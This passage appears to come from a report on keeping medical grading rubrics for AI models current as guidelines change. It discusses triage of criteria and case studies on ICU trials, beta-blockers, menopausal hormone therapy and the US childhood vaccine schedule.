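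To keep scores comparable when criteria change, evaluators can store the models' answers and grade them again under the new release. This needs computing time but no further work from physicians. It isn't possible for retired models whose answers were not saved. Comparisons over time matter less to developers who use the rubric for training, but they should change criteria between training runs, since a change partway through could look like a sudden gain or loss in the model's ability.

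Correcting a criterion doesn't change a model already in use. If a developer corrects a criterion in March, trains the next model in June and releases it in September, users will receive the old advice for six months, or longer if they keep using the older model. To know which models a withdrawn criterion affected, the developer needs a record of the rubric release used to train each one. It can then test those models on questions based on the change, as Bergamaschi and colleagues did, and supply the current guidance with each user's question until a corrected model is ready.

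Retraining with the corrected rubric may not be enough, because a model that always gives the old advice never produces a better answer to reinforce. In that case, the developer would have to add example answers that give the current advice, perhaps through preference training of the kind Wu and colleagues used.

### Which criteria to review first

No team will recheck every criterion each month, so the order of review matters. The following triage rule uses the features that best predicted how long recommendations lasted, together with the damage that an old criterion could do:

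1. Start with any criterion whose source has a new edition, a withdrawal notice or a new safety warning since the last check. Suspend it until a physician has compared the old passage with the new one.
2. Next, take criteria that name a drug, a dose, a threshold, a screening age or a diagnostic test. Put those with no recorded source at the front, because no change in a source can ever trigger their review. Rank the others by the number of new studies on the question since the last check.
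3. Where two criteria rank equally, begin with the one that can cancel a whole answer's score, and then with the one whose source supports the most questions.
4. Leave criteria on explanation, format and asking for context until last.

Ranking by the number of new studies has some support. In the Spanish sample, reviewers who checked only the half of the recommendations with the most new studies would have found 72% of the problems. That sample covered only four guidelines. A team would also have to run the literature searches before it could rank anything, although counting new papers with software costs far less than having a physician read them.

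Criteria that can cancel an answer's score deserve priority in updates because a mistake in one overrides the rest of the rubric. In Med Evidence Bench, an answer that triggers any safety-critical criterion scores zero, and *GAPS* fails an answer for a single critical error. About a quarter of Med Evidence Bench's criteria concern safety. If one of them, written under the old blood-pressure threshold, forbade medication for patients with a risk below 10%, a correct plan for the 57-year-old man would score zero.

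The first step would find nothing in HealthBench, because its criteria have no recorded sources. A developer could instead start by having a model pick out the criteria that name drugs, doses, thresholds, ages or tests, then ask physicians to add a source and a date to each one as they review it. The next round would then take less work.

The rule should set the order of review but never permanently exempt a criterion, because the study of systematic reviews found no feature that predicted early failure. A team could reserve perhaps one check in ten for criteria chosen at random from the bottom of the list. If those are wrong as often as the ones at the top, the ranking isn't working and the team should change it.

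## Should the newest guideline always replace the older criterion?

Most methods for keeping criteria up to date rewrite the old criterion when a new guideline appears, and this is right for most changes. A professional society publishes dated recommendations under its own name, usually with the evidence, and outsiders can criticise them. A rubric developer who privately decides that the society is wrong offers none of that, and few developers employ a specialist in every field. Always using the newest guideline also stops a company from picking the advice that suits it. Guidelines also carry some legal weight. *Position* notes that following one can help clear a doctor accused of malpractice, although departing from one does not by itself prove negligence.

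The rule of always adopting the newest guideline is only as reliable as that guideline, however. A panel may have revised its advice too early or too late, or revised only part of it, and a government may change a recommendation for reasons other than new evidence.

### Treatments adopted after one hospital's trial

In *Positive single-center randomized trials and subsequent multicenter randomized trials*, Kotani, Turi and colleagues (2023) searched three leading journals up to the end of 2016 and found 19 single-hospital trials in intensive care that reported significantly fewer deaths. Researchers later retested 16 of these findings in 24 larger trials across several hospitals and confirmed only one, the use of epinephrine in cardiac arrest. For 14 of the others, the larger trials found no significant difference in deaths. The remaining treatment, tight control of blood sugar, raised deaths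 in the larger NICE-SUGAR trial.

Before the larger trials reported, guideline panels had recommended or suggested the treatment from seven of the 16 retested trials. They still did so for five of the seven after the retests. Two of the seven trials tested the same treatment, so the panels adopted six different treatments and kept four.

| Treatment | Patients in the single-hospital trial | Patients in later trials, and effect on deaths | First position in a guideline | Latest position |
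|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early goal-directed therapy (a fixed set of targets for the first hours) for sepsis | 263 | 4,201; no difference | Recommended, 2004 | Not mentioned |
| Tight control of blood sugar | 1,548 | 6,104; more deaths | Recommended, 2004 | Advised against |
| Breathing support without a tube, for patients with weak immune systems | 40 and 52 | 374; no difference | Some evidence of benefit, 2015 | Suggested |
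| Amiodarone for cardiac arrest that resists shocks | 347 | 3,026; no difference | Recommended, 2006 | Suggested |
| Terlipressin for bleeding in the upper gut | 76 | 380; no difference | Suggested, 2018 | Suggested |
| Giving blood only at a lower threshold, for bleeding in the upper gut | 921 | 936; no difference | Recommended, 2016 | Suggested |

Panels had good reasons to keep some of these treatments. Equal survival with fewer transfusions is a good reason to transfuse less. A trial of 374 people could easily miss a modest benefit from breathing support, and the panel on cardiac arrest did weaken its wording on amiodarone. A drug may also be worth giving because it stops bleeding, even if it doesn't reduce deaths.

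The sepsis case is more worrying for a rubric. A developer who always followed the latest edition would have begun rewarding early goal-directed therapy in 2004, based on a trial of 263 patients in one hospital, and might have continued until the 2017 edition left it out. For six of the cited trials, guidelines eventually either dropped the trial or advised against the treatment, a median of nine years after first citing it.

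Kotani and colleagues conclude that findings from one hospital should not contribute to guidelines. A rubric developer can be less strict. If a new recommendation depends on one small trial, the developer could stop penalising the older care but wait for a larger trial before giving points for the new treatment.

### Beta-blockers after a heart attack

Guidance can also lag behind the evidence. Doctors adopted beta-blockers for people recovering from heart attacks after trials in the 1970s and 1980s, when they could not yet routinely reopen blocked arteries. The evidence for this use was much better than the evidence for giving the drugs before surgery. But it later became doubtful whether they still help patients whose hearts pump normally, meaning that the left ventricle ejects at least 50% of its blood with each beat.

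REDUCE-AMI, a trial of 5,020 heart attack patients with normal heart pumping published in 2024, found that 7.9% of those on beta-blockers died or had another heart attack, compared with 8.3% of those not on them (hazard ratio 0.96, confidence interval 0.79 to 1.16). In February 2025, the American heart societies nevertheless gave early beta-blockers their strongest recommendation for all heart attack patients who could safely take them. The 2023 European guideline had been more cautious about patients with normal pumping.

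Two more trials, published in August 2025, seemed to disagree. REBOOT, with about 8,500 patients in Spain and Italy, found no benefit from beta-blockers. BETAMI–DANBLOCK, with 5,574 patients in Norway and Denmark, found that 14.2% of patients on beta-blockers died or had a serious cardiovascular event, against 16.3% of the others. The difference was mainly due to fewer new heart attacks. Both trials included people with mildly weakened hearts (an ejection fraction of 40% to 49%), and they counted different events.

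Researchers then pooled the individual patients' records. Among 17,801 people with normal heart pumping, the hazard ratio was 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07), so any benefit is small. Among 1,885 people with mildly weakened hearts, it was 0.75 (0.58 to 0.97), which favours the drugs.

The American recommendation of February 2025 came before all of this evidence except REDUCE-AMI. A developer who followed it through 2025 would have rewarded beta-blockers for every patient after a heart attack, while one who reacted only to REBOOT's headline result might have deleted the points for everyone, including the patients with weakened hearts who probably benefit. The better correction adds the heart's pumping function to the criterion, and anyone who read the trials could have made it before the end of 2025.

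### Menopausal hormone therapy

In the 1990s millions of American women took oestrogen, alone or with a progestogen, partly to relieve the symptoms of menopause and partly because they believed it would prevent heart disease and dementia. The Women's Health Initiative tested that belief in more than 26,000 women. In 2002 the researchers stopped its trial of the combined pill early because of higher risks of breast cancer, heart disease, stroke and blood clots. Prescriptions fell sharply, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added a boxed warning, its most prominent safety warning, to the drugs.

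The participants were on average 63 years old, older than many women who begin treatment (WBUR, *New guidelines prioritize hormone therapy for menopause symptoms*, 2026). Later analyses found smaller risks in women who start before 60 or within ten years of menopause. In November 2025 the FDA began removing the statements on cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warnings, and in February 2026 it approved the first six new labels (FDA press release, 2026). Three more patches followed on 30 October (Los Angeles Times, *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes*, 2026).

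Shaw Local's *FDA removes menopause hormone therapy warning after 20 years* (2026) reports that the FDA kept the risks of heart disease and breast cancer in the main text of the label, and kept a boxed warning about cancer of the womb lining on oestrogen-only products that act on the whole body.

In October 2026 the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists updated its advice on menopause symptoms for the first time since 2014. A co-author told NPR (*Hot flashes, night sweats, insomnia*, 2026) that the safety of hormone therapy is now "well-established". The college recommends hormone therapy as the first treatment for moderate to severe hot flashes in women who can take hormones. According to La Opinión's *Conoce las nuevas directrices sobre los síntomas de la menopausia* (2026), it advises starting before 60 or within ten years of menopause, after discussing the woman's risks,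 and sets no fixed date for stopping.

Critics of the label change objected mainly to how the FDA made it. Castanet's *FDA will remove long-standing warning from hormone-based menopause drugs* reports that some experts wanted the agency to consult its independent advisers publicly first. Critics also disputed broader claims by Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, who cited figures suggesting that the drugs may reduce heart disease and Alzheimer's. In the Associated Press' *FDA to Remove Warnings on Hormone Therapies for Menopause*, JoAnn Manson, a Harvard professor of medicine, said the evidence for such broad benefits was not "as conclusive or definitive" as he described, but she supported removing the warning.

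Only part of the 2002 reversal has therefore been undone. Herrera-Perez and colleagues include the use of hormone therapy to prevent chronic disease in postmenopausal women among their 396 reversals, and neither the new labels nor the college's advice on symptoms restores that use. The FDA does say that randomized studies show fewer deaths and fractures among women who start hormone therapy early. A 2015 review cited by Herrera-Perez and colleagues found no effect on deaths from any cause, but it also included women who started later, so both statements could be true.

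The source of a criterion mattered here. Castanet reports that guidelines already recommended the drugs, for a limited time, to younger women without complicating risks, and that the new labels mostly match this. A criterion a physician took from the old label would have gone out of date in 2026, while one taken from a guideline might have needed only a change to the length of treatment.

### The childhood vaccine schedule

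In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the childhood vaccine schedule with advice from an outside panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices. In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 panel members and appointed new ones, who later voted against recommending hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. The CDC recommended vaccinating all children against 17 diseases until January 2026, when it cut the number to 11, according to WCPO's *Judge blocks Trump administration's revised childhood vaccine schedule* (2026), though other outlets count the vaccines differently. The American Academy of Pediatrics, which had already sued, asked a federal court to restore the earlier schedule.

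On 16 March Judge Brian Murphy suspended the January changes, the new committee's votes and 13 of its 15 appointments (Reason, *Federal Judge Blocks RFK Jr.'s Arbitrary Changes to Childhood Vaccine Policy*, 2026). He found that the academy was likely to show that the changes broke the law. According to Your Local Epidemiologist's *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health* (2026), a newsletter that sides with the academy, he found that the CDC had bypassed the committee that Congress requires it to consult, that the new committee was not fairly balanced, and that the government gave no real explanation beyond following a presidential memo.

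President Trump returned to the subject on 10 August with an executive order. According to MundoNow's *Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), all children would receive vaccines against 11 diseases, while those against hepatitis A and B, rotavirus, influenza and several others would go to high-risk groups or depend on a discussion with a doctor. The order also calls for splitting the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine into three injections once single vaccines are available. In *The White House Takes Another Shot at Changing U.S. Childhood Vaccine Recommendations* (2026), KFF expected no immediate or sweeping effect, because courts had blocked similar steps and states were increasingly setting their own policies.

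By mid-November the January changes were still on hold. Jaxen (2026), a critic of the old schedule, says in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* that the government appealed only the suspension of the appointments and that the committee's next meeting is due in February 2027. The appeal may succeed, as Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* reports that one appeals judge could not tell what authority the suspension rested on.

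Kennedy cited the old members' financial ties to drug companies, according to *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers* (2026) in The Defender, which belongs to Children's Health Defense, a group that wants to join the case. In *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, Siri, a lawyer critical of the academy, argues that those members promoted vaccines with little regard for safety. The White House says its order will build public confidence and leave parents more choice. The academy calls the order "unscientific and dangerous", and its president says no new scientific evidence supports major changes. The academy still recommends protection against 18 diseases, and more than 210 organisations signed a statement against the order.

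The judge ruled on procedure, not on which vaccines children need. But the government's stated reasons concern trust, choice and the conduct of the old committee, not new findings about any particular vaccine. The academy therefore has the stronger case on the medical question.

Suppose a rubric gives 6 points for recommending hepatitis B vaccine for every newborn. A developer who always followed the newest federal statement would have removed the points in January, restored them in March and perhaps removed them again in August, with no new evidence about the vaccine. Choosing the newest document does not settle which advice to follow either, because the academy's schedule also dates from 2026. Federal advice can also stop. UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked* describes a new influenza vaccine, approved in August for people aged 50 and over, that has no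 recommendation because the committee cannot meet.

### Should patients' outcomes replace guidelines?

Kaul and Khurshid argue in *Position* that guidelines in general are poor ground truth for judging a model's answers. Panels write for human readers, so they keep their decision trees simple and leave out unusual patients. They also meet rarely, so clinicians must reconcile old advice with new evidence themselves between editions. A model that relies on guidelines may therefore give answers that are easy to defend but wrong for the patient.

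Their main example is an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen legs, taken from a published case report. Diltiazem was causing the swelling, and the furosemide she took to treat it was lowering her potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and simplified her other pills. When Kaul and Khurshid gave the case to OpenEvidence, its answer, which it described as guideline-directed, raised the furosemide dose and added more drugs. A single case chosen to make the point cannot show how often this happens, but guidelines seldom cover this kind of problem.

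They propose training models more on real patients' records that link each treatment to what happened next, and testing them more on whether they can predict the results of randomized trials. Hardly anybody does this now. Of 789 published evaluations of language models that were nominally about treatment, 702 (89%) took their right answers from guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 used real outcomes and could be reused as a benchmark.

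Kaul and Khurshid answer several objections in their paper. One is that medical records are fragmented and hard to use. They concede that most databases are not ready for large-scale training, and ask only for a gradual shift. Another is that randomized trials have flaws of their own, such as too few or unrepresentative patients. They reply that a model can learn from a trial's design how far to trust its result. A third is that any medical AI in use must conform to guidelines. They answer that AI should help settle medical controversies instead of repeating them.

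The intensive care trials are a hard test for this proposal. Those 19 trials randomly assigned patients and measured deaths, yet larger trials confirmed only one of the 16 that were retested. A model trained to predict their results would have learned mostly false lessons until the larger trials arrived, a median of eight years later. Discounting small single-hospital trials would have helped, as Kaul and Khurshid suggest, but a good guideline panel can do that too. Patient records are riskier. Observational studies before 2002 had linked hormone therapy to less heart disease, probably in part because healthier women took it, and a model trained on such records could have learned the same error.

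Outcomes also arrive too late to score a single answer, because a rubric reward grades within seconds and a drug may prevent a heart attack that would have happened years later. Nobody sees what would have happened to the same patient on the other treatment. And outcomes can't settle how much extra risk of breast cancer a woman should accept for relief from hot flashes. The practical use of outcome data in rubric training is to help physicians decide which guideline-based criteria to trust, as the pooled beta-blocker results do.

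### Replace, drop or rewrite

A developer with a contested criterion can replace it with the newest advice, drop it, or rewrite it to reward an answer that gives the date, the source and the disagreement. Suppose that in 2024 a physician wrote three criteria for a 53-year-old woman whose periods stopped two years ago, whose hot flashes wake her every night, and who asks whether to take hormones:

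- +8 if the answer says that hormone therapy carries a boxed warning about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia
- +7 if it asks about past breast cancer, blood clots, stroke or heart disease
- +5 if it names a treatment without hormones

The first criterion no longer matches the revised labels. Its replacement gives 8 points for recommending hormone therapy first if she has no condition that rules it out. The developer can make the rewritten version a single criterion, worth 8 points only if the answer makes that recommendation, attributes it to the obstetricians' college in 2026 and says that experts dispute whether the drugs prevent heart disease or dementia. Alternatively, the developer can give 4 points for the recommendation, 2 for the source and year, and 2 for mentioning the dispute. Each answer in the table also meets the other two criteria.

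| Answer | Left alone | Replaced | Dropped | Rewritten as one criterion | Rewritten in three parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the old boxed warning | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recommends hormone therapy first | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Recommends it first and promises protection from heart disease and dementia | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Recommends it first, with the source, the year and the dispute | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

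Replacing the criterion corrects the outdated warning but does not distinguish a careful answer from one that promises too much. Dropping the criterion avoids rewarding any particular side, but it leaves the woman's actual question ungraded, so an answer that never mentions hormones could score 1.00.

The single rewritten criterion has a less obvious fault. It gives the plain current answer the same score as the outdated one, so if a model never produces the full answer, the reward doesn't train it to prefer the current one. Splitting the criterion avoids this because the settled advice earns points by itself. The answer that claims protection still scores 0.80, so the developer should add a penalty of perhaps 4 points for presenting that benefit as proven, which would lower the score to 0.60.

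Rewarding dates and sources has drawbacks. A model that answers from memory may invent a citation, and a grader may mistake a real one for a fabrication, as GPT-4.1 did. Someone whose husband is choking needs instructions, not the history of the guideline. Training could also teach a model to report a controversy where hardly any exists. On the other hand, a dated statement such as "In 2026 the college recommended hormone therapy first" will still be true in 2030, and the reader can see how old it is.

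The choice of policy should depend on what is in dispute. Replacing the older criterion is right when a panel changes its advice on good evidence and no comparable body objects. When a recommendation rests on one small trial, it is better to drop the criterion, at least until a larger trial reports. The three-part version suits hormone therapy, where the advice on symptoms is firm but the claims about prevention are not. For the beta-blocker criterion, describing the patient more narrowly matters more than noting the disagreement.

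The developer should keep the old criterion for the childhood vaccines, because an answer that gave equal space to both positions would make the medical evidence look more divided than it is. A parent may still need to know that federal advice is in dispute, since insurance cover can depend on that advice. The rubric could reasonably give a point or two for saying which body recommends the vaccine and keep most of the points for the recommendation itself.
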